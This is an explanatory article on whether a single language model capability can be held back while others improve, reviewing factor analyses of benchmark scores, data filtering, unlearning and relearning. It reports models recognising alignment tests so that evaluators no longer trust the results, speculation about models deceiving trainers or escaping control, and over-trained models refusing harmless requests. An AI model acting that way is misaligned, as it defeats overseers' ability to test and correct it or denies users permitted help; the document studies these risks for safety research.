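# Few dimensions, many skills: whether one language model capability can be held back while the rest improve

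## What it means to hold back one capability while the rest improve

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text and can then answer questions, write software, summarise documents and, in recent versions, work through long tasks on a computer with little help. These abilities tend to improve together. A new model that is better than its predecessor at mathematics will usually be better at programming and biology too, although the tests share hardly any content. This is a problem for some researchers, and now some companies, who are worried about particular abilities and want to hold one back while the rest improve. The ability they want to lower, remove or delay is the *target capability*, and everything they want to keep is the *retained capabilities*. *Decoupling* means keeping the target capability low while the retained capabilities stay high or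 keep improving.

The argument for holding back one capability is that today's safety methods, so far as they work, depend partly on models lacking certain abilities. Before a release, for example, developers put a model into staged situations and watch whether it lies or cheats. The test is useful only if the model behaves as it would elsewhere, and a model that can recognise a test may not. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants, the outside evaluator Apollo Research saw Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remark so often that it was facing a test that Apollo no longer took its own results as reliable evidence of how the model would behave. If the ability to recognise tests had arrived two years after everything else, researchers would have had two more years, and better models to help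 them, to build tests that still work on models with that ability. The proposal concerns the order in which capabilities arrive, so someone can support it without wanting to withhold any capability permanently.

The usual candidates for delay are a model's knowledge of itself and its situation, the ability to carry out long projects unsupervised, and skill with weapons or cyberattacks.

For self-knowledge, *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) lists what a model would need to know to deceive the people training it: that it is in training, how the training procedure works, how training differs from real use, and what its overseers reward and look out for. A model could hardly work all this out from nothing, so the essay proposes leaving the relevant documents out of the training text.

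The ability to carry out long projects is more difficult to hold back, because customers badly want it. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* bases its argument on a skill it calls "stepping back", which means noticing that an approach is failing, dropping it and returning to the larger goal. Long projects probably require this skill, and a model with a fully general version of it might also step back from the goal of doing what people ask. The argument needs four separate premises, and its author is openly unsure that all of them hold. If they do, the risky skill is part of the ability that customers want. Michael Cohen and colleagues, in an article summarised in CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), want governments to stop developers from building any sufficiently capable long-term planning agent, because testing whether such an agent would escape control may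 give it the chance to escape. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a narrower restriction. It would reserve for an international project only the very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or at other potentially catastrophic technologies, and leave companies free to do the rest.

Cyber skill is the capability that companies have tried to hold back. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 release announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, that it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The next month, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson's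 *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

### Where skills come from and how researchers measure them

Developers build a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns from a vast collection of text to predict each next word, or piece of a word, from what precedes it. It picks up some chemistry simply because some of the text is about chemistry. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further, on much less material, to improve it at particular jobs. Much of this now takes the form of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Both stages adjust the same enormous set of numbers, the model's *weights*, which have no labelled portion for a subject such as virology.

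A developer who wants a model to know less virology can intervene at several stages. *Data filtering* removes documents or passages on a subject before the model trains on them. *Unlearning* changes a trained model's weights to remove particular knowledge or a particular skill. A developer can also put a filter between the model and its users, which restricts access to the skill but leaves the model unchanged.

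Researchers check whether any of this has worked by scoring models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Two benchmarks *correlate* when models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. The correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when models with high scores on one benchmark tend to have neither high nor low scores on the other.

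With dozens of benchmarks there are hundreds of such pairs, and *principal component analysis* summarises them. A *principal component* is a weighted sum of benchmark scores. The procedure chooses the weights of the first component to account for as much of the variation between models as possible, then chooses a second to account for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The share of the variation that a component accounts for is its *explained variance*. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation among 77 open models. When nearly all benchmarks have positive weights in the first component, it is natural to read that component as a *general capability factor*, though it only summarises the scores and does not show what produced them. A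 model's *residual* on a benchmark is what remains of its score after subtracting the part the factor accounts for.

### Side cost and spillover

A general capability factor could defeat decoupling in two quite different ways.

One is *side cost*, the loss in retained capabilities that comes from lowering the target capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the idea of "savants", models that excel in some fields and are ignorant of others, but warns that this ignorance might reduce capabilities more broadly. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that people need virology both to develop vaccines and to synthesise pathogens. They also conjecture that most of the performance models lose in safety training comes from restricting what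 the models can do, rather than from teaching them to follow people's intentions. Their evidence is thin, chiefly that over-trained models tend to refuse harmless requests. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that strong coding ability is very valuable commercially, and that much of it is equally useful to attackers.

The other is *spillover*, the gain in the target capability that comes from training on other things. The developer withholds the subject without harming the retained capabilities, but the target capability emerges anyway. Siddiqui and colleagues describe one route, in which a model that never saw the hazardous material may piece it together from harmless facts and general reasoning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) reports something similar in OpenAI's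 o3 model. During reinforcement learning that included no alignment tests, the rate at which the model identified such tests as tests in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. That figure counts only what the model wrote down, so it measures the habit of mentioning tests as much as the ability to recognize them, but nobody was training for either.

Side cost and spillover can vary independently. Removing a subject might deprive a model of much neighbouring knowledge and still keep the target capability down for years, which would mean a high side cost and low spillover. Or it might do no other damage but stop working with the next, larger model. The 2023 essay on self-knowledge acknowledges both possibilities in its list of objections. Machine-learning papers might be unusually good training material, so that leaving them out would weaken the model generally, and a very capable model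 might infer the missing parts. The essay answers that the forum posts are a tiny fraction of the text and that filtering takes little enough effort to be worth trying even if it works imperfectly. Both answers are reasonable guesses, but the essay offers no experiment to support either.

The same dispute arises over speeding up a capability. Some safety researchers would like to advance one helpful ability, such as philosophical reasoning, ahead of the others. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* gives reasons to doubt that they can. Training on logic problems has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and a method that taught models philosophy might well teach them to reason about any messy question, including those in AI research. The paper's author would change their mind if shown examples of a narrow capability speeding up in a language model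 without a more general mechanism behind it. Anyone who hopes to hold a capability back needs similar examples.

### One matrix, two explanations

Even if one component explains nearly all the variation in benchmark scores, there may still be a separate capability to remove, as an example with two skills shows.

Suppose that researchers test a large number of models on skills A and B, and that every model's scores have the form

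A = g + a

B = g + b

where g differs from model to model and counts equally towards both skills, while a and b are small amounts peculiar to each. The *variance* of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. Let g have a mean of 10 and a variance of 9, let a and b each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let all three vary independently.

Variances of independent quantities add, so A and B each have a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. Their *covariance*, the average product of their differences from their means, is 9 because they share only g. Their correlation is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), or 9/(√10 × √10) = 0.9.

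Principal component analysis works on the table of these numbers, the covariance matrix, which has rows (10, 9) and (9, 10). The components are its *eigenvectors*, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and the stretching factor, or *eigenvalue*, is the variance along that direction. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (19, 19), so the eigenvalue for that direction is 19. Multiplying by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the eigenvalue for that direction is 1. The first component is therefore proportional to the sum of the two skills, and it explains 19/20 of the variance, or 95%. The difference between the skills explains the other 5%.

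One possibility is that g is a single ability, such as general reasoning, that both skills use, and b is whatever B's own training adds or fails to add. Another is that the skills share no ability, and g is the amount each developer spends on training A and, separately, on training B, because customers want both. Developers with more money then end up with models that are good at both. The two explanations produce identical scores, and therefore the same correlation, eigenvalues and 95%.

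A strong model with g = 16 and a = b = 1 scores 17 on each skill. If g is a shared ability, a developer who withholds training on B can lower only b. Even if b drops by two standard deviations, from 1 to −1, the model still scores 15 on B. If g is a budget, withholding that training takes away all 16 points of g from B, and the score falls to 1.

| | Shared ability: A | Shared ability: B | Separate budgets: A | Separate budgets: B |
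|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer trains both skills | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Developer withholds B's training | 17 | 15 | 17 | 1 |
| Next generation (g = 20), still withholding | 21 | 19 | 21 | 1 |

If A and B depend on a shared ability, g, withholding training from B has almost no effect. Because of spillover, B is higher one generation later than it was when the developer was training it. The developer could still force B down to 1, but only by cutting g to 2, which would have the side cost of lowering A from 17 to 3. If A and B have separate budgets, B nearly disappears, A loses no points, and the developer has money left over.

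Real models presumably lie somewhere between. If 10 of the 16 points came from a shared ability and 6 from separate spending, withholding B's training would leave B at about 10, and the matrix could still be the same. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the two extremes the "deep" and the "contingent" world and grants that scores look nearly the same in both. They must, because the scores come from models whose developers were trying to improve everything. The 95% therefore describes how models differ when no training is withheld. To learn the effect of withholding training, someone has to try it, preferably on one of two otherwise identical models.

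### What to ask of each case

Such comparisons exist, of varying quality, and three things about each of them matter.

To measure the loss in retained capabilities, we have to compare the altered model with an otherwise identical one that had ordinary training. The choice of benchmarks matters a lot, because a model may lose no ability in history but a lot in areas of biology closely related to the subject its developer removed.

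Spillover takes longer to detect, because a low score on the target capability today does not rule it out. Detecting it requires tracking that score as the model grows or trains further on other things while the developer continues to withhold the capability. Complex skills may be easier to hold back over time than simple ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update cites early evidence that filtering works better against help with weapons development than against offensive text, perhaps because the complex skill depends on many particular facts that a model cannot easily guess.

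Removals also differ in how durable they are. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it, where the model stops showing a skill that its weights still contain. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a plan for handling incidents with advanced models, makes the same point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model to behave acceptably. This training steers the model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove the ability to produce them. Researchers usually test durability through *relearning*, in which they train the altered model further and record how many steps, how much text or how much computing it takes for the capability to return. Forethought lists relearning among the main risks of its own plan, since third parties could fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one.

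How durably a skill must be held back depends on who has the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers and controls how customers fine-tune the model can accept a skill that would return after a day's training. If it publishes the weights, anyone can do that training and restore the skill. Siddiqui and colleagues respond to the objection that holding back a skill is therefore futile by arguing that making it harder to restore still stops most attackers, who have limited resources. That seems right if restoring the skill is hard enough, which can be judged only from the relearning figures.

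## Principal components of the benchmark scores of 77 open models

Ruan and colleagues arrived at the figure of nearly 80% while looking for a way to predict the abilities of large language models without paying to train any. Researchers usually make such predictions with a *scaling law*, a formula that relates the performance of several models to the amount of computation used to train them. The models have to come from the same developer and be trained the same way, and few published series contain more than five sizes. By 2024, however, anyone could download hundreds of models from different developers, and Ruan and colleagues wanted to know whether one formula could cover them all.

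The scores cover 77 models from 21 *families*. A family is a set of models that one developer trained at several sizes in much the same way, such as Meta's Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly its weights). All 77 were *base models*, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned, because fine-tuning would have complicated the comparison. Most families learned from general text, but StarCoder and CodeLlama specialised in computer code, and Phi learned from synthetic text written by other models. The eight benchmarks were MMLU for general knowledge; ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande for common sense; GSM8K for mathematics; HumanEval for programming; TruthfulQA for truthfulness; and XWinograd for ability in several languages.

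The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first component is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, and the researchers interpreted it as general capability. The second gives most weight to mathematics and programming, so they called it reasoning. The third is mostly programming.

Those names can be misleading, because a model can get a high "reasoning" score partly by doing badly on some other test. This happens because principal components are at right angles to one another, so if the first has only positive weights, every later one must have some negative weights. The researchers also tried a method that forbids negative weights and again found groups of benchmarks they could name, though two of the new components overlapped.

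A benchmark can also behave quite differently from the rest without this showing in the 97% figure. The researchers centred the scores but did not rescale them before computing the components, so benchmarks with a wide spread have more influence on them. HellaSwag scores run from 27% to 89%, while TruthfulQA scores run only from 32% to 60%. In the Pythia family, HellaSwag scores rose from 27% for the smallest model to 70% for the largest, while scores on TruthfulQA, one of the eight benchmarks, fell from 48% to 33%. The larger Pythia models may have absorbed more of the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about.

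### Compute as a shared driver

The formula has two parts. One relates a model's benchmark scores to a short list of capabilities:

B(i,m) ≈ γ(i) · S(m)

B(i,m) is the score of model m on benchmark i. S(m) is the model's *capability vector*, which here means its scores on the first three principal components, and γ(i) is a list of the benchmark's three weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

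The other part relates the capabilities to training:

S(m) ≈ θ(f) log C(m) + ν(f)

C(m) is the *compute* used in training, the total number of arithmetic operations. Ruan and colleagues estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Each family f has its own slope θ(f) and intercept ν(f), both lists of three numbers, one per component. On the first component, a straight line in log C accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family (R² above 0.9). The fit was generally looser on the second and third.

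Substituting one equation into the other gives

B(i,m) ≈ [γ(i) · θ(f)] log C(m) + γ(i) · ν(f)

Within a family, then, every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points to a given benchmark, at least until scores approach their ceiling. More compute raises all the benchmark scores together, because a single training run uses one compute budget for everything in the training text. This is a third possibility besides the shared ability and the separate budgets of the two-skill example.

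If the capability vector contained only one number, γ(i), θ(f) and ν(f) would be single numbers too, and any two models with the same score on HellaSwag would have the same score on HumanEval, regardless of who trained them or on what text. No training recipe could then change programming ability separately from common sense. With three numbers, a family can have a high intercept on one component and a low one on another. The researchers describe families as differing only in how efficiently they convert compute into capability, but this efficiency is separate for each component, so their equations allow a family to be efficient at common sense and poor at programming.

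The smaller components also improve prediction. For most tasks, the researchers fitted their formula to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2, then predicted how the other 30 would do on tasks outside the eight benchmarks. Three components gave the most reliable predictions overall. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, with reasonable success. A good part of the variation that the general capability factor does not explain therefore reflects real differences between models rather than noise.

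The researchers also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two collections of *agent* tasks, in which a model takes many actions in sequence. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had the largest weight in the fitted formula for both collections. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a model's programming skill while holding back its ability to work through long projects. But the weights come from correlated benchmarks and a fairly small set of models, and they don't show whether programming skill produces agent skill or whether developers who cared about one also trained the other.

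### Models trained on code, and models that hardly saw any

Ruan and colleagues published the individual scores, so readers can check how far the choice of training text moves a model away from the common pattern. The table lists some of these scores in percent, with compute in units of 10²¹ operations.

| Model | Compute | General knowledge (MMLU) | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Programming (HumanEval) |
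|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 84 | 43.8 | 77.7 | 12.8 |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 93 | 32.1 | 47.2 | 34.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 106 | 31.1 | 60.8 | 33.5 |
| OPT 66B | 71 | 27.0 | 76.3 | 1.2 |
| XGLM 7.5B | 22.5 | 27.8 | 60.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 840 | 69.8 | 87.3 | 29.9 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 1,268 | 59.7 | 78.2 | 54.9 |

StarCoderBase and the smallest Llama-2 model used almost the same amount of compute, but StarCoderBase solved well over twice as many programming problems and scored 30 points lower on common sense.

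CodeLlama allows nearly a before-and-after comparison, because Meta made it by continuing to train Llama-2, mostly on code. For the 7-billion-parameter version, about half a trillion extra tokens raised the HumanEval score by 21 points and lowered MMLU by 13 and HellaSwag by 17. The 70-billion-parameter version used twelve times the compute and still departed from the common pattern, gaining 25 points on HumanEval and losing 10 on MMLU and 9 on HellaSwag.

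These developers were adding a skill, but a model family that lacks one is more relevant to decoupling. Meta's OPT models probably saw very little code. From the smallest model to the largest, compute rose about 500-fold and HellaSwag scores rose from 31% to 76%, but HumanEval scores rose only from zero to 1.2%, or two of 164 problems. XGLM, a multilingual family, is more extreme. Its largest model matches CodeLlama 7B on HellaSwag and comes within six points of it on five other benchmarks, but it solved no programming problems.

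Phi is a similar example with a different missing skill. Phi-2 beat the smallest Llama-2 on MMLU, ARC-C and HumanEval with about a quarter of the training compute, not counting any compute the developers used to generate the training text. It scored 53% on the multilingual test, on which the smallest models in the collection score about 50% by guessing. Presumably its training text was almost all in English.

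So the first component can explain nearly 80% of the variation even when particular families lack a skill almost completely. This is fairly good observational evidence that decoupling is possible, but OPT and XGLM are weak models by present standards. HumanEval also requires complete working programs, so a model that has half learned to program will score zero. The two ordinary Llama-2 models suggest how general progress might produce a skill. With ten times the compute, the HumanEval score rose from 12.8% to 29.9%, not far short of the small code specialists. Llama-2's training text almost certainly included some code, so we can't tell how much of the gain was spillover from other text and how much came from better use of the code.

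### One factor or three

Psychologists have long used a related method, *factor analysis*, to look for a few abilities behind many test scores. Factor analysis gives each test its own error term, which absorbs quirks such as confusing instructions. Principal component analysis has no such term, so the quirks end up in the components. Percentages from the two methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

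Two studies from 2023 seem to contradict each other. According to Ruan and colleagues, David Ilić's *Unveiling the general intelligence factor in language models* found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation in scores on two public leaderboards. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic". They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation, or 82% in total (the figures are rounded).

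Part of this disagreement comes from how analysts present factors. After finding a set of factors, they can *rotate* it, replacing the factors with combinations that reproduce the correlations equally well and are easier to name. Rotation tends to divide the explained variance more evenly. The three-factor solution is rotated, so the 33% for its largest factor isn't comparable with the 80% for an unrotated first component.

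The average correlation between the 27 tasks is 0.56, which implies that an unrotated first component would have explained at least 58% of the variance. If each of the 27 scores is rescaled to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 27. The sum of the rescaled scores, divided by √27, has a variance of 1 + 26 × 0.56, or about 15.6, which is 58% of the total. The first principal component is the weighted sum with the greatest variance, so it must account for at least that much. The scores in the three-factor study therefore also have a large common dimension, and the three factors describe the same scores in finer detail.

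They are also the less certain part of the result. Twenty-nine models are very few for factor analysis, and the statistical model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on a standard index where the usual minimum is 0.90. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and got nearly the same three groups of tasks, which gives the grouping some support.

The most relevant finding concerns *instruction tuning*, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuned models tended to have higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.44) and lower language-modelling scores (−0.50), so a single stage of training seems to move two abilities in opposite directions. But not every model followed this pattern. OpenAI's smallest tuned model, a version of GPT-3 called ada, scored −4.00 on language modelling against −0.51 for the untuned version, with no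 real gain in reasoning. The largest tuned model, davinci, scored 3.58 on reasoning against −0.02 for the untuned version, and its language modelling was if anything slightly better. Tuning may have harmed language modelling mainly in small models, although OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two versions.

In 2024, Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac studied a much larger sample, 591 models, and started from a theory of human abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2025), describes how they assigned the tasks on a public leaderboard to abilities that psychologists distinguish in humans, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, and tested whether the models' scores followed that division. They could not get an acceptable fit. The scores did fit a general factor behind every test, which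 accounted for 65.6% of the variance, plus one other factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Models' abilities do not seem to divide the way human abilities do.

The single large factor also appears in newer models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. They used *parallel analysis*, which retains a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. Only one factor met this criterion. It explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark was strongly related to it.

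| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić (2023) | Two public leaderboards | The leaderboards' own | Factor analysis | One factor, 85% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Factor analysis, rotated | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | 8 benchmarks | Principal components | First nearly 80%, first three 97% |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | One public leaderboard | Factor analysis from a prior theory | General factor, 65.6%, plus one other |
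| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |

### Which tests and which models

The number of factors depends first on which tests people include. Factor analysis can find an ability only if some test measures it, and finds it easily if several do. Burnell and colleagues included four pure language-modelling tasks, which make up most of their language-modelling factor. The eight benchmarks behind the 97% figure included no such tasks. The 2026 analysis used ten benchmarks that the field already recognises as standard measures of intelligence, which favours a single factor.

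Haznitrama and colleagues used a test that would probably have disturbed the pattern. They adapted three tests from neuropsychology and gave them to ten models. The models' average scores on the three correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the model completes a visual pattern, had almost no relation to those benchmark averages (0.09). The Raven's scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract puzzles, though only six models had scores on both. With so few models, neither of the Raven's correlations is precise. Still, a leaderboard with half a dozen picture puzzles might well have produced a second factor. None of the studies tested weapons knowledge, cyberattacks or a model's knowledge of its own situation separately, so their percentages don't show how closely those skills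 follow the rest.

The choice of models matters as much, and large leaderboards are less informative than their size suggests. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the website Hugging Face, had results for 4,576 models when it closed to new entries in March 2025, but they represented only 64 architectures, and many were small modifications of the same few base models.

If a leaderboard contained 1,000 variants of one strong model and 1,000 variants of one weak model, any two tests on which the strong model leads would correlate almost perfectly, even though the 2,000 entries amount to a single comparison between two models. If one original model were good at programming but poor at common sense, and the other were good at common sense but poor at programming, scores on the two skills would correlate negatively. Ilić and Gignac tried to deal with this problem by reducing 3,862 models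 to 591, using both clustering methods and judgement. Kearns kept all 4,395 models that had complete results, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

Companies may also publish only the models that did well in their own tests, as Kearns points out. A model that was excellent at chemistry and bad at everything else would probably never reach a leaderboard. If so, the scores understate how much two skills can differ when someone tries to separate them.

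### Model size as a confounder

Two tests can correlate because something else affects both. In language models, one such influence is the number of parameters, which developers often publish. Larger models do better on nearly everything. Humans have no comparable design setting, so the methods psychologists developed for human test scores don't account for one.

Kearns argues that this leads researchers to mistake size for ability. If an analysis contains only test scores, the first factor will be whatever makes those scores vary together most. That is largely model size, which researchers then call something like general ability. Kearns proposes adding the number of parameters to the statistical model as an influence on the capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. The thesis applies this *structured capabilities model* to 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from the leaderboard.

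Kearns first ran a simpler check, predicting each score from the model's size alone and then correlating the residuals. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the puzzle set. Removing its effect lowered the average correlation between sets from 0.64 to 0.48.

A rough calculation shows why the drop was no larger. Suppose size explains 30% of the variation in each of two tests whose correlation is 0.64. The correlation that remains among models of equal size is

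(0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.49

which is close to the observed figure. For the correlation to disappear, size would have to explain 64% of each test. The largest component also shrank only moderately, from about 62% of the total variance to 49%. Size is therefore a real confounder, but a large common dimension remains after removing it.

The correlation that remains after adjusting for parameters need not reflect a shared ability either, because the number of parameters is a poor proxy for compute. Meta trained the first 7-billion-parameter Llama on one trillion tokens and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on fifteen trillion. In the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, the newer model used about 18 times as much compute and scored 66% on MMLU, compared with 36% for the older one. Adjusting for parameters treats the two as nearly identical. Differences in compute like this one, along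 with better training text, probably explain some of the remaining correlation.

The full version of the model gives a more striking result, but size does not seem to be the reason for it. Besides adding size, Kearns rescaled the scores. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test cannot fall much below the rate of guessing or rise above 100%, so it tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. The rescaling straightens the curve by stretching out differences near both ends. Fitting the model with and without each change gave these results:

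| Version | Shares of the jointly explained variance |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 72% and 16%, the rest small |
| Rescaling only | 41%, 37% and 14%, the rest small |
| Rescaling and size | 41%, 36% and 14%, the rest small |

Putting the scores on the new scale is enough to split the dominant factor, and adding size then changes almost nothing. The three main factors in the full version still follow size about as closely as the old dominant factor did. The thesis therefore makes a better case that the number of factors depends on the units of measurement than that the dominant factor really reflected size. It is also unclear whether the new factors are more useful. They predicted scores on puzzle sets left out of the analysis with a smaller average error than principal components did (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

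Whether the common dimension is an ability or just compute matters to anyone who wants to hold back a skill. If it is mostly compute, removing the skill need not damage a central ability that the others depend on, and the effect on other skills could be small. Spillover is harder to rule out, because the next model will have more compute either way. In the OPT models, 500 times as much compute barely improved a skill that the training text probably hardly covered. A model that can reason through unfamiliar problems might do better with the same gap in its training.

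## Epoch's single capability scale for frontier models and what it leaves out

Developers mostly want to hold back skills in their newest and strongest models, and the study of 77 open models is of limited help there. Companies rarely publish the size of such models or the compute used to train them, and most of the eight benchmarks are now too easy for them. Scores on newer tests are public but incomplete. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines these scores into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single number would poorly describe a model that lacks one skill, so the index's errors matter here as much as its successes.

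### One number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Gaps are hard to avoid, because older models would score close to zero on any test difficult enough to separate the newest ones. The researchers therefore estimated the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, on a single scale:

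score(m,b) = σ(α(b) × [C(m) − D(b)])

C(m) is the capability of model m, and D(b) is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α(b) determines how quickly scores on b rise as models improve. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 100% along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Take two imaginary benchmarks, both with a slope of 4, and three OpenAI models with the capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated for them. The formula predicts these scores:

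| Model | Capability | Benchmark of difficulty 2 | Benchmark of difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 17% | 0.4% |
| o1 (high setting) | 2.28 | 75% | 5% |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 2.65 | 93% | 20% |

The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose someone tests a new model only on the harder benchmark and it scores 20%. Undoing the logistic function gives log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. Dividing by the slope and adding the difficulty gives a capability of 2.65, which we can compare with that of a model tested only on the easier benchmark. In practice, nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the observed scores. This works only if enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

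The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty does not change the predicted scores, nor does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving Winogrande, the common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI now estimates the index with Bayesian statistics, which also show how uncertain each value is.

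Like a one-component version of the formula by Ruan and colleagues, Epoch's formula has no term for a model that is ahead in programming but behind in virology. If a developer held back a model's virology skill, the loss would appear only in the model's residual on virology tests. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index despite being very good in its own field.

### How well the number predicts individual scores

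On average, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on benchmarks with more than 40. These percentages measure the fit to scores used in the estimates, so new scores would probably be somewhat harder to predict.

Even a formula that fits well can miss real strengths and weaknesses of individual models. If it accounts for 71% of the variance, its typical error is √0.29, or about 54%, of the standard deviation. That is about 11 points on a benchmark where the standard deviation between models is 20 points.

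Some of these errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair faults in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Ho and colleagues predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for code and Google DeepMind trains its models more for images.

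The index also predicts a result outside its inputs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and checked it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data to compare. General capability therefore predicts the ability to complete long tasks better than most individual benchmarks do. However, METR's tasks are mostly about software, and no developer in the sample was trying to keep the time horizon short.

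### Claude models at one end of the second component

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham looked for further dimensions in nearly the same data. He used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. He stretched the scale near 0 and 100%, then filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models, because principal component analysis needs a complete table.

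The first component captured about half the variance, well below the nearly 80% that Ruan and colleagues found, presumably because these benchmarks are more varied and the models are closer together in ability. Its weights are all positive and fairly even. Among the benchmarks that make up most of the component, they range from 0.30 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 0.19 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

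In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline significant and the rest looked like noise. These benchmarks have the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What it involves | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work as an agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
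| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

Burnham first described this component as being good at agentic tasks, bad at vision and perhaps bad at mathematics. A colleague said it was Claude. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

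The method forces some weights to be negative, as it did for the "reasoning" component of the 77 open models, so a model's position shows only how its agent skills compare with its vision and mathematics. This does not mean that improving agent skills makes a model worse at mathematics. GPT-5 is near the bottom, though it was one of the strongest models overall.

Filling in the missing scores can also hide decoupling. If a developer had withheld a skill and nobody had published the model's score on it, Burnham's method would have given the model the average score of five ordinary models.

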